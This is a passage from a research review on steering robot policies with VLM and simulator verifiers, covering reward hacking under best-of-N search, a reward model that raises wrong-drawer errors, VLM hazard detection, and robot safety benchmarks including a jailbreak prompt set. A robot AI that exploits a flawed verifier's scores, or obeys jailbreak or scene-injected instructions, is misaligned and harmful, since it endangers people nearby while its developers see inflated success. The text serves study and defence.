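| V-GPS | 9.9% | 50.5% | 27.3% |
| RoboMonkey | 71.2% | 63.9% | 68.1% |
| EVE, Pivot only | 74.7% | 63.4% | 69.8% |
| EVE, Primitive only | 73.1% | 61.3% | 68.0% |
| EVE, both | 76.2% | 66.9% | 72.2% |

RoboMonkey's gain shrinks to one point with this stronger policy, and V-GPS makes the policy perform much worse. Ali and colleagues suggest that the trained verifiers do worse because they score one action at a time, which can make the motion incoherent. This can't fully explain V-GPS's result, since RoboMonkey also scores single actions and did no serious damage. EVE's own figure benefits from some tuning, because Ali and colleagues searched for the best weighting of the two verifiers on each task.

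An EVE query to the VLM takes 11.6 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for a RoboMonkey decision in the same tests. EVE's average episode was still shorter, at 333 seconds against 378, because it makes so few queries. For a robot in a home, the timing of the pauses matters more than the average. EVE stops to consult the VLM just when the policy is in difficulty, and a slipping glass would fall before the query finished. The trigger also misses a policy that is consistently wrong, because its successive plans agree.

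### Successes that steering turned into failures

An average success rate doesn't show how many episodes failed because of steering. Ali and colleagues looked for such episodes in a simulated home, where a mobile robot had to put an object in its place. They reran the episodes that had succeeded without steering, this time with Pivot alone, Primitive alone and both together. Some of these episodes failed under each setup. Most of the failures were either placement failures, often after the object had already reached its target, or excessive collisions.

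With both verifiers, success on this task rose from 56.85% to 58.63% of 1,008 episodes, a net gain of 18 successes. Many combinations of failures turned into successes and successes turned into failures could produce that gain. For example, if steering made 5% of the 573 original successes fail, it must have made 47 of the 435 original failures succeed. A gain this small could also be chance, and some of the episodes that went from success to failure might have failed on a second run without steering.

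The benefit was no more reliable on the other household tasks. In an earlier set of results, Ali and colleagues tested the three arrangements on six tasks, and steering lowered success in six of the 18 comparisons. Three of those drops occurred with Primitive, including the largest, from 17.9% to 13.8% when the robot had to pick up objects while tidying.

EVE raised a false alarm whenever it intervened in an episode that would have succeeded anyway. A false alarm only causes a delay if the system can do nothing but stop the robot, but EVE changes the robot's motion, so its false alarms can cause the accident it was supposed to prevent.

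This benchmark takes some account of safety, because a placement episode fails if the cumulative contact force exceeds 7,500 newtons. Steering also rescued episodes that had originally failed for this reason, so excessive collisions may have become more or less common overall. The success rate cannot show which, because a new collision and a rescued placement cancel out.

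## When more search against a flawed verifier makes the robot less safe

Drawing more candidates makes reward hacking more likely, because there is a greater chance that one of them is a bad action that the verifier scores too highly. Beyond some number of candidates, the robot may therefore behave worse even though the scores of its chosen actions keep rising. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value.

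*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test on a robot policy. The verifier is a physics simulator with deliberate errors, not a VLM, so the researchers could measure exactly how wrong each winning score was.

### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose each candidate has a true quality T and the verifier adds an error E, so the score is S = T + E. If T and E are independent standard normal variables, the score has a standard deviation of √2. Let m(N) be the expected value of the largest of N independent standard normal draws. The highest score among N candidates is then √2 · m(N) on average.

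Because T and E vary equally, on average half of any score is quality and half is error:

E[T | S] = S / 2

The winner's score therefore exceeds its true quality by m(N)/√2 on average. Since m(5) = 1.16 and m(50) = 2.25, the excess is 0.82 with five candidates and 1.59 with fifty.

The winner's true quality rises by the same amounts, from 0 for a random candidate to 0.82 and then 1.59, so growing overestimation is not harmful in itself. When scores and quality are jointly normal, choosing the best of N candidates raises true quality by ρ · m(N) standard deviations, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality. The search is therefore almost useless when ρ is near zero, and harmful only when ρ is negative.

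For quality to rise and then fall, the errors have to be systematic or have heavier tails. In an invented example, 30% of a policy's candidates are good, 69% are bad and get low scores, and 1% are bad but get the highest scores of all. Best-of-N then succeeds if the sample contains a good candidate and none of the overrated ones, which has probability

0.99^N − 0.69^N

The success rate rises from 30% with one candidate to 79% with five and 88% with ten, then falls to 61% with 50 and 47% with 75. Yet the verifier would be 99% accurate in a test on randomly chosen candidates.

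In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study how the tails of the reward's error distribution affect language model training, where a penalty usually keeps the model close to its starting point. If the errors have light tails, relaxing the penalty can raise true quality without limit. If they have heavy tails, so that huge errors are less rare, *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that some policies reach arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the original model.

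Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true quality of best-of-N's output changes direction at most once as N grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The verifier's score rises in all four cases, so a developer needs an independent measure of quality to tell them apart.

### A simulator with known errors

Khattar and colleagues tested a version of π0.5 trained on the safe demonstrations that come with *LIBERO-Safety*. The 60 test cases came from four groups of tasks: grasping objects by a safe part, interacting with a simulated person, avoiding obstacles on a table, and avoiding a hand that holds an object. Each group has five tasks at three levels of difficulty, and the training data leaves out the hardest level. In the human-interaction group, the hardest level rewords the instructions. They ran each case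 ten times with 1, 5, 10, 30, 50 and 75 candidates.

The verifier simulates the first five control steps of each candidate and computes

R = 0.5 · S + 0.5 · T

S is the safety score, which is 0 if the simulator predicts no violations and falls to −1 as violations accumulate. T runs from −1 to 1 and rewards progress, such as approaching, grasping and carrying the right object. The robot executes five steps of the winning candidate and then samples again. An episode can last 200 steps, so with 75 candidates per round the verifier may score 3,000 in total.

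The robot acted in a simulation, so an unaltered copy of that simulation was a perfect verifier for the next five steps. Khattar and colleagues then introduced one of three errors. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm to each coordinate of the predicted object positions, or they changed the physics so that the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The errors affected only the scores, because the chosen actions ran in the original simulation.

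The table shows results over all 60 cases. Safe completion means finishing the task without a violation.

| Verifier | Candidates | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Perfect | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Position noise | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Average of the three flawed verifiers | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |

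On average, even the flawed verifiers helped slightly in this experiment. They achieved about half of the perfect verifier's gain in safe completion but only about a fifth of its reduction in violations.

Position noise removed most of both benefits, probably because it made the progress score unreliable. That score reaches its limit when the gripper moves 8 cm closer to an object or carries it 10 cm closer to its goal, and the noise was about as large as these distances. The chosen actions had an average predicted reward of 0.190, which fell to 0.020 when Khattar and colleagues rescored them without the noise.

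Some tasks became less safe as the search grew. These are the results for some of the groups and tasks that Khattar and colleagues singled out:

| Tasks and verifier error | Candidates | Safe completion | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human interaction, hardest level, strong response | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Obstacle avoidance, easiest level, position noise | 30 → 75 | 32% → 20% | 14% → 18% |
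| Handing over a soda can, position noise | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
| Placing a banana, weak response | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

In the banana task, the robot finished the job in every episode with both five and fifty candidates, but unsafe successes doubled from four to eight out of ten.

Khattar and colleagues chose these cases after seeing the results, so they show what can happen but not how often. Each figure in the first two rows comes from 50 episodes, and each figure in the last two comes from ten. The human-interaction result held up when the researchers used 18 runs per task. Safe completion fell from 77% to 64% and violations rose from 13% to 20%, while safe completion with the perfect verifier stayed above 80%. A similar reversal in obstacle avoidance was weaker with the extra runs.

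The human-interaction result also doesn't fit the usual pattern of reward hacking, because the average predicted reward fell too. The obstacle-avoidance row is a clearer case, since its predicted reward rose from 0.182 to 0.202 while the reward without noise fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217, though such a small drop could be chance.

### Unsafe actions that the verifier misses

A verifier can select an action that it predicts will violate a safety constraint if the action makes enough progress to have the highest total score. Khattar and colleagues call this an accepted unsafe choice. In their formula, a collision in one of the five steps lowers the total by 0.1, while closing the gripper on the right object raises it by 0.2, so even a perfect verifier would score an action that does both above one that does neither. A developer can prevent this by giving safety more weight or by rejecting every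 candidate with a predicted violation.

A missed unsafe choice is an action that causes a violation the verifier did not predict. Rejecting candidates with predicted violations does not prevent this, because the dangerous candidate has the same safety score as a harmless one. Both pass the filter, and the robot executes whichever makes more progress.

Khattar and colleagues applied such a filter to saved decisions from the 40 easier cases, with position noise in the predictions. The filter chose an unsafe action that had passed as safe at 95 decisions when it had five candidates and at 161 when it had 75. For the two physics errors, they counted such choices in episodes run with the ordinary weighted score. As the number of candidates grew, the count rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm responded too weakly, and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly. A filter would have chosen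 the same actions. Each had passed as safe and won on total score, so it had the highest progress score among the candidates that looked safe.

Some of the rise from 95 to 161 missed choices may come from situations where a smaller search would have made the robot stop. With five candidates, no candidate passed the safety filter at 268 decisions, and Khattar and colleagues left these decisions out of the count. With fifty or more candidates, at least one always passed. Khattar and colleagues did not test whether stopping would have been safe in those situations.

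Two of these findings should also hold for VLM verifiers, because they follow from selection itself. The winning score becomes more inflated as the search grows, and a filter cannot catch a hazard that its own model did not detect. A check that uses a different source of information, such as a touch sensor, might catch it.

The numbers are less likely to carry over. Most of the VLM-based systems described so far, including RoboMonkey and VERITAS, choose among 5 to 16 candidates, whereas the group results above worsened between 30 and 75 candidates. But a VLM's errors are often systematic, unlike the simulator's random position errors. If a VLM overlooks a glass, it will probably do so for every candidate that passes through the glass, and a larger search is more likely to include such a candidate.

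A larger search can also invalidate a guarantee. Wan and colleagues point out that conformal prediction no longer gives its stated coverage once a system filters cases by the verifier's scores, since the filtered cases differ from those used for calibration. UPS avoids this if it calibrates the whole procedure as the robot will run it. But a developer who calibrated UPS with ten candidates and then switched to 75 would have to recalibrate it.

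### Softer selection and new weights

If the top score is the one most likely to be inflated, the robot might do better by not always choosing it. Soft best-of-N, which Khalaf and colleagues study in language models, draws a candidate at random, with higher scores more likely to win. Khattar and colleagues gave candidate i the probability

p(i) = exp(β · R_i / σ) / Σ exp(β · R_j / σ)

where σ is the typical spread of scores at one decision. At β = 0 all candidates are equally likely, and as β grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N. If two scores differ by one typical spread, the better candidate is about 7 times as likely to win at β = 2 and about 9 million times as likely at β = 16. At the higher setting, only near ties leave much to chance.

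| Verifier error (75 candidates) | Best-of-N: safe completion | Violations | Soft selection: safe completion | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak response, β = 16 | 48.7% | 7.8% | 53.0% | 5.2% |
| Strong response, β = 8 | 47.8% | 9.5% | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| Position noise, β = 2 | 44.5% | 9.8% | 45.8% | 8.2% |

The gains are modest, and with 600 episodes per figure, some could be due to chance. The table also shows favourable settings that Khattar and colleagues found on the same cases. No single β was best for every error, and a robot's developer would not normally know which error the verifier has.

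Two of the soft-selection results exceed the 49.8% that the perfect verifier reached with ordinary best-of-N. This too may be chance, but the verifier is "perfect" only in that it predicts the next five steps correctly. The action that looks best over those five steps may still lead to a failure later, so even this verifier's score is a proxy for what the user wants.

Khattar and colleagues also tried changing the weights on safety and progress, a method they adapted from *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026). For each verifier error, they searched for the weights that gave the chosen candidates the highest reward in the unaltered simulator. On the hardest human-interaction tasks with strong response, soft selection under the old weights produced 34 safe completions out of 50 and six episodes with a violation. The new weights raised safe completions to 43 and reduced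 episodes with a violation to two.

The method was unreliable on the full set of cases. It helped slightly with strong response, but with weak response, safe completion fell from 54.2% to 48.8% and violations rose from 3.2% to 5.1%. With position noise, safe completion rose from 45.5% to 47.7%, but so did violations, from 8.5% to 9.2%.

In the position-noise case, the best weight for safety was exactly zero. The tuning procedure maximised an average of safety and progress, and the noisy safety score evidently added nothing useful to that average. Setting its weight to zero changed little in this benchmark, but a developer who tuned weights automatically could switch off a robot's safety score by accident. The tuning also needs the true reward of many candidates from the same moment. These rewards are easy to get from a simulator but not from a real robot, which can execute only one of the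 candidates.

### A good test score can hide a bad target

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, found larger losses with small networks trained on preferences, again not VLMs. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise it. Their planner makes 256 noisy copies of a 20-step plan from an imitation-trained policy, averages them with weights proportional to exp(score/λ), and executes the first action of the result. Lowering λ gives high-scoring plans more weight, and as λ approaches zero the average becomes the best-scoring plan. The planner tested the plans in the true simulator, so prediction errors could not explain the failures.

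In one task, a simulated arm had to open a drawer, and the imitation policy alone succeeded in all ten runs. One of the researchers then compared 300 pairs of clips, and a scorer was trained on those choices. With the lightest search against this scorer, the arm still opened the drawer in all 20 runs. With harder search, it failed in all 20, and true return, a measure of task performance, fell 76% below that of the imitation policy. In a recorded episode, the arm pulled at the air about 10 cm in front of the handle.

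A standard check would have missed the problem, since this scorer agreed with 97% of the preferences held back for testing. The weakness came from 55 pairs that the researcher could not tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose labelled all 300 pairs in the correct order, hard search opened the drawer in six of ten runs, but it never did when they left out those 55 pairs and labelled the rest correctly. A scorer can do well on the test by getting easy comparisons right, but the planner chooses among plans that differ only slightly.

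A scorer therefore has to be tested on the candidates it will rank. Another scorer, trained on 500 artificial labels, was 88% accurate on held-out pairs, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with true return on the planner's own candidates. If errors are normally distributed, choosing the best of fifty candidates with that correlation would improve true quality by only 0.16 standard deviations.

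Bakshi and Bose also derive how bad the overestimation can get when the errors are not normal. If the errors across N candidates have a standard deviation σ, the winner's error can exceed the average error by as much as

σ · √(N − 1)

This is 2σ with five candidates and 7σ with fifty, compared with averages of 0.82σ and 1.59σ in the normal example. The advantage in score usually grows much more slowly than √N, so a developer who knows only the size of the errors can guarantee less as the search grows.

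In a test of best-of-N search on the drawer task, a verifier trained on 500 artificial comparisons scored 530 when choosing among 16 candidates, while a single noisy action scored 755. A verifier trained on 2,000 comparisons beat the single action at every N. On a window-opening task, search helped with every amount of training data, so it isn't always harmful when labels are few.

The safest remedy in these experiments was to rank 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates and use the rankings to decide how much to search. When the simulator supplied the correct rankings, the arm opened the drawer in all 50 runs, and the planner did not search at all when it used the scorer trained on human labels. When the person who had labelled that scorer's training data also ranked the 100 pairs, the drawer opened in only five of ten runs, because the rankings shared the scorer's mistakes. With a different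 person's rankings, it opened in all ten.

Wan and colleagues similarly argue that average accuracy may be enough for a verifier that sorts existing recordings, but that a search can find and exploit even a rare kind of mistake. They found that published accuracy figures for robot verifiers came from candidates not selected for high scores, so the figures overstate how reliable the verifiers would be in a search.

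### A VLM reward model and the wrong drawer

Evidence that a VLM-based scorer has such a weakness comes from Robometer, the reward model that ViTaL uses to choose among candidates. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) builds this model on Qwen3-VL-4B, an open VLM, and inserts special markers among the video frames. Small output layers, trained on the VLM's internal state at each marker, estimate the robot's progress, the probability of success and which of two videos shows the task done better.

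The training data contains more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and human demonstrators. It includes failures, videos run backwards to imitate lost progress, and videos paired with the wrong instruction, for which the correct progress is zero. When Liang and colleagues used Robometer as the reward for further training on a real arm, success on one task rose from 20% to 85%. With RoboReward, an earlier VLM-based reward model, success reached only 55%, partly because the model often gave the top score for picking up the wrong object.

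Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, found a similar problem with Robometer when they used it for training rather than for steering at run time. They further trained a diffusion policy that opens the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's success probability as the reward. For comparison, they trained other copies of the policy on RoboReward and on the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. They counted a wrong-object failure when the robot opened the upper drawer further and failed to open the middle one.

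| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |
| True drawer opening | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training on Robometer raised success, but on the real arm it also nearly tripled the rate of opening the wrong drawer, which a developer who tracked only success would miss. Training on the true measurement hardly changed that rate.

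Robometer also did well on the usual accuracy test. When Luo and colleagues compared a random success with a random failure from the starting policy, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. But the rate was only 54% when the robot had opened the wrong drawer, compared with 91% when it had failed in some other way, usually by making little progress. Wrong-drawer failures made up 17% of all failures, so they lowered the overall rate only to 85% (0.83 × 0.91 + 0.17 × 0.54 ≈ 0.85).

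Robometer's scores evidently depended on the kind of task but not on which drawer the instruction named. The scores collapsed when Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to picking up a cup. When they changed it to opening the top drawer, Robometer still scored executions that opened the middle drawer higher than those that opened the top one.

### Why successes and wrong-object failures rise together

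Training of this kind usually aims for a high reward while staying close to the starting policy. The best compromise has a known form. If every execution with a given outcome gets the same score,

new share ∝ old share × exp(score / temperature)

A lower temperature means stronger optimisation. Soft best-of-N approaches the same distribution when the number of candidates is large, with β/σ in place of 1/temperature. Khalaf and colleagues show that ordinary best-of-N also closely approximates this distribution if the number of candidates is drawn at random from a particular distribution. Training a policy and selecting its actions at run time therefore have similar effects on which outcomes become common.

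In an invented example, a policy succeeds in 20% of attempts, acts on the wrong object in 10% and makes no progress in 70%. A reward model gives these outcomes scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.2, the shares become:

| Outcome | Old share | Score | Old share × exp(score / 0.2) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20% | 0.8 | 10.92 | 71% |
| Wrong object | 10% | 0.7 | 3.31 | 21.5% |
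| No progress | 70% | 0.1 | 1.15 | 7.5% |

Wrong-object failures more than double even though the reward model ranks all three outcomes correctly. They replace attempts that made no progress, which scored much lower. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average score exceeds the average over all attempts, which is 0.3 here.

Ordinary best-of-N does something similar with these numbers. With five candidates, the robot succeeds if at least one is a success, so its success rate rises to 67%. It acts on the wrong object if the five include no success but at least one wrong-object attempt, which has probability 0.8⁵ − 0.7⁵, or 16%. Wrong-object failures stay above their original 10% until the robot has nine candidates. A robot that fails by doing nothing is usually safer than one that fails by moving the wrong thing, so a small search can increase harm here even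 if the verifier ranks the candidates correctly.

Stronger optimisation would eventually remove wrong-object failures in this example, because successes have the highest score. If some wrong-object executions scored higher than successes, the success rate would fall instead. Luo and colleagues observed this when they kept the diffusion policy fixed and trained only the choice among 24 starting noise patterns, which is closer to run-time steering. In one run with Robometer, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. Training the same choice on the true measurement gave 54 successes, so the fixed policy was capable of much better.

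This explanation suggests a test that developers can run before any optimisation. They run the starting policy, label the outcomes and compare the average score of wrong-object failures with that of the executions those failures could replace. In all nine studies, the test correctly indicated whether training would increase these failures, and Luo and colleagues made seven of the predictions in advance. For example, when the task was to stack a named cube, the test flagged one of three arrangements. After training on Robometer, stacks with the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

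Luo and colleagues also developed a way to correct the score in simulation. After each execution, the program returns every object that the instruction does not name to its original position, renders the images again and has Robometer score them. An execution that opened only the upper drawer then appears to have achieved nothing. On the real arm, policies trained in simulation on the corrected score opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original score. Both sets of policies succeeded about equally often. ViTaL could not apply this correction directly, because its world model would first have to predict the scene with those objects back in place.

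## Whether VLMs recognise physical danger

A VLM can correctly judge how a task is going and still miss that the arm is about to hurt someone or break something. If a robot carrying a cup to a shelf is about to hit a glass with its elbow, the task is on track until the collision and, by most success tests, afterwards too. Robometer's scores, for example, estimate progress and success but not harm.

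Gemini Robotics ER 2 is a Google DeepMind VLM that plans a robot's steps and monitors them on video. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model sorts video frames into five levels of progress with 57.4% accuracy, where guessing would give about 20%. It is much better at finding the moment when something happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. That error is large for preventing a collision, since a gripper moving at 30 cm a second covers about 29 cm in that time.

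### Early warnings on mobile robots

Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, tested whether VLMs can see danger coming. They used 25 recordings of wheeled robots driving through buildings and outdoor crowds, 34,912 frames in all. The models were Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision, open VLMs with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no extra training for the task. Each received the latest 2 to 32 camera images, in some tests with speed and laser distance readings, and chose one of three labels:

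- Safe: the robot has enough free space and doesn't need to slow down, stop or swerve.
- Potentially unsafe: the situation may soon become unsafe if the robot keeps moving.
- Unsafe: the robot is touching or extremely close to a person or obstacle, or can no longer avoid a collision.

The best accuracy was 73.4%, but a program that always answered "safe" would have scored 71.6%, because that share of the frames was safe. No model in any configuration recognised more than 15 of the 1,419 unsafe frames (1.06%). With 32 images and no other sensor data, Qwen labelled 92% of the safe frames correctly, 31% of the potentially unsafe ones and none of the unsafe ones.

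The near-zero result is partly due to the labels. In one set of recordings, a frame was labelled unsafe if a pedestrian was closer than 60 cm, and potentially unsafe if the pedestrian was between 60 cm and 1.2 m away. The prompt didn't mention these distances, so a VLM could reasonably give the milder label to a frame with someone 55 cm away. Farooq and colleagues also suggest that blur and blocked views make the moment of contact hard to recognise.

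For preventing accidents, the milder label is more useful anyway, because it can come while there is still time to brake. Farooq and colleagues therefore treated "potentially unsafe" as a warning and calculated how early it had to arrive:

T_required = T_reaction + T_brake + T_margin

T_brake is the robot's speed divided by its deceleration. Under the most generous standard, a warning was useful if it came between T_required and T_required plus five seconds before the unsafe event. The table shows what happened before the 86 unsafe events in the recordings.

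| Model and input | Useful warning | Too early | Too late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, 2 images | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
| InternVL, 6 images | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen, 6 images and sensor data | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 |

With six images, InternVL gave some warning before 84 of the 86 events, but a monitor that warned constantly would have covered all 86. These counts leave out warnings that were not followed by an unsafe event, and InternVL raised many false alarms. It labelled only 54.3% of all frames correctly, so it must have mislabelled at least 6,000 of the 25,000 safe frames, even if all its correct answers were for safe frames.

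Confidence scores would not reliably filter out the bad warnings. Qwen's confidence tended to be higher when it was right, but InternVL's tended to be higher when it was wrong if it received 26 or more images without sensor data. In that setting, a confidence threshold would discard more of InternVL's correct answers than its wrong ones.

These were small models, and a leading model might do much better. The results also may not carry over to a robot arm. Danger for a mobile robot depends mostly on distance, whereas an arm has to touch things to do its job. A monitor that treated every object within 35 cm as a hazard would raise an alarm at each grasp. Whether a contact is dangerous depends on what the arm touches, how hard and at what point in the task, but cameras show force poorly and the gripper can hide the contact from view. But an arm often works in front of a fixed camera with little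 else moving, which should make the images easier to interpret.

### Google DeepMind's safety tests

ASIMOV, a family of safety tests from Google DeepMind, covers a wider range of hazards. In *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues test whether models know, for example, that a box may be too heavy to lift or that nobody should hand hot coffee to a child. Version 2.0 has three parts. In the first, the model reads scenarios based on real injury reports and answers questions about the risk and its severity. In the second, it answers similar questions about AI-generated videos. In the third, it has to point to objects in an image while obeying a physical constraint, such as a limit on what the gripper can hold.

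Google's models have improved on these tests with each generation. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 was better than its predecessor at recognising risks, understanding the consequences of actions and knowing when to intervene. Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* reports that version 1.6 beat the general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash on tasks based on injury reports, by 6% with text and 10% with video. These gains don't show how many dangers the model still misses or how often it objects to something harmless.

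Hansen and Xu report further gains for ER 2 in obeying physical constraints and detecting nearby people. In their tests, the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and restarted it once the area was clear. This is closer to what a runtime monitor has to do, although a person walking into view is easier to notice than a cup about to tip. Google DeepMind (2026) also introduced a test of whether a VLM that directs a robot refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when unsure. UPS tries to add these abilities to policy steering.

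The largest published improvement is in resisting dangerous requests. In November 2026, DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of 1,500 prompts that try to make a robot do something harmful. Gemini Robotics 2.5, working with the general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon, responded safely 98.8% of the time, compared with 73.5% for ER 2, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. But a robot that refuses dangerous requests may still cause harm while following a harmless instruction, for example by knocking over a pan of hot oil.

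In Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*, DeepMind's head of robotics, Carolina Parada, said the new system can also spot hazards while it works and change its path to avoid them. The system runs on cloud servers, which adds a delay, so it may recognise a hazard but still fail to avoid it in time.

Google DeepMind combines the VLM with other safeguards, including physical systems such as collision avoidance. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids using the model for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Text or objects placed in a scene can also mislead a VLM that controls or oversees a robot, a risk that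 Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) include in their survey of attacks, *Vision-Language-Action Safety*.

### Safety rules for a whole execution

To measure how often a VLM misses harm in manipulation, researchers need a reliable record of when harm occurred. Three benchmarks from 2026 provide such records in simulation. They test robot policies and calculate violations from the simulator's data on positions, contacts and speeds, rather than using a VLM as the judge.

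SafeManip, which Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEMANIP*, developed, checks rules about the order of events. One rule covers grasping:

□( grasped → ( stable U released ) )

The box means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and U means "until". Whenever the gripper holds an object, the grasp must stay stable until release. Taken literally, the rule would penalise a run that ends with the robot still holding the object securely, so the program that applies it makes an exception for such runs.

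The rules fall into eight categories: collisions, grasping, releasing, cross-contamination, starting an action safely, moving parts such as doors, keeping contents inside a container, and reaching into enclosed spaces. Cross-contamination depends on the order of the robot's actions. If a robot handles raw meat and then a clean bowl, the bowl becomes unsafe but looks the same in the final image. A VLM that judges only that image, or a short clip of the last movement, cannot detect the problem.

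Huang and colleagues tested seven policies on LIBERO and on 50 kitchen tasks from RoboCasa365, another simulated benchmark, and also applied the rules to human demonstrations. They counted rule instances, each of which is one rule applied to particular objects in one run. In the kitchen tasks, the policies violated 6.6% of rule instances and people violated 0.73%. On LIBERO, the figures were 0.8% and 0.10%. Part of this gap comes from comparing successful demonstrations with policy runs that include failures. Failed runs broke rules 1.7 to 7 times as often per opportunity as successful ones.

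The program seems to raise few false alarms. A human reviewer agreed with all 81 violations it found in the demonstrations, but could see the program's verdicts. The reviewer checked only 19 cases that the program had passed, so the review provides much less evidence about missed violations.

On LIBERO, policies that succeeded more often also broke fewer rules per opportunity. This was an exception to the pattern that Wan and colleagues found across other benchmarks. In the kitchen, success and rule-breaking had no clear relationship. Huang and colleagues also compared three ways of training the same VLA there. Success ranged from 17.8% to 54.7%, but all three versions broke a rule at about 5% of opportunities. The most successful version held objects more securely than the least successful one but more often failed to put them in the right container.

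### Robots that are safe because they do nothing

A policy that never touches anything won't spill or break anything either. ManiGuard, which Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MANIGUARD*, introduced, separates this kind of safety from careful work. Its 200 household tasks include taking a dish from a crowded table without toppling the others and putting the lid on a container before carrying it. Each run has one of four outcomes:

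| | No violation | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | Safe success | Unsafe success |
| Task not completed | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |

Peng and colleagues also record whether the robot touched any object relevant to the task, which they call engagement. The overall violation rate is then

P(violation) = P(engaged) × P(violation | engaged)

Without training on these tasks, three VLAs avoided violations in 78% to 83% of runs but completed the task in fewer than 2%. In between half and four fifths of the runs without a violation, the robot never touched a relevant object.

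Peng and colleagues then trained policies on 8,000 demonstrations that followed the rules. For π0.5, engagement rose from 41% to 84%, while the violation rate among engaged runs fell from 54% to 21%. The product of the two, the overall violation rate, fell from about 22% to 18%. The other two VLAs also broke the rules less often once they touched something, but they touched things so much more often that their overall violation rates rose, from 16.7% to 23.8% for π0 and from 16.8% to 37.3% for SmolVLA, a smaller model.

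After training, 6% to 21% of successes were unsafe, depending on the policy. The trained π0 and π0.5 completed 32.0% and 31.8% of tasks, but the share of runs that broke the rules was six percentage points higher for π0. A developer who compared only success rates would have no reason to prefer π0.5.

### Hazards before, during and after a task

In one task from SafeStage, the robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle is standing on the can. If it moves the can straight away, the bottle falls, but the run still passes an ordinary success test because the can reaches the plate. *SAFESTAGE* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 97 tasks of this kind and sorts them by when the robot first needs to act differently. In 27, it has to deal with a hazard before it moves the target. In 40, the danger comes from the motion itself, such as carrying a dumbbell too close to a pair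 of glasses. In the other 30, the robot can leave something in an unsafe position, so the simulation runs for five seconds after the task is complete to show whether anything falls or rolls away.

The table shows the average results of four policies, none of them trained on these tasks.

| When the hazard matters | Success | Safe success | Share of successes that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before moving the target | 30.5% | 3.8% | 87% |
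| During the motion | 34.8% | 17.1% | 51% |
| After completion | 35.2% | 5.6% | 84% |
| All tasks | 33.7% | 9.8% | 71% |

Luo, Zhang and colleagues designed each task so that the most direct solution is unsafe, so the 71% is not an estimate for ordinary household work. ManiGuard's lower figures come from policies trained on safe demonstrations. The results still show that these policies rarely look for a safer route when the obvious one is dangerous.

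Telling the policies about the danger didn't help much. A general request to work safely left success unchanged and raised safe success only from 9.8% to 10.1%. A prompt that named the hazard, for example by telling the robot to move the bottle before moving the can, lowered success to 22.0% and safe success to 5.9%. Similarly, in an exploratory test by Huang and colleagues, a long list of safety rules cut one policy's success from 43.9% to 6.9% but its violation rate only from 71.8% to 65.1%.

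To steer a robot away from a hazard, a VLM must both recognise the hazard and change what the robot does. If it only adds a warning to the base policy's instruction, the policy may be unable to act on it. Selecting a different candidate action or stopping the robot doesn't require the policy to interpret a warning.

SafeStage also provides evidence that many of these hazards are visible. Reviewers who knew the safety requirement but not the program's verdict watched videos of 240 runs. They agreed with about 96% of the violations the program had flagged, and the program caught 99% of the violations they identified. Giving a VLM the same task would directly test whether it recognises harm in manipulation, but Luo, Zhang and colleagues didn't do this.

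### What success rates hide about steering

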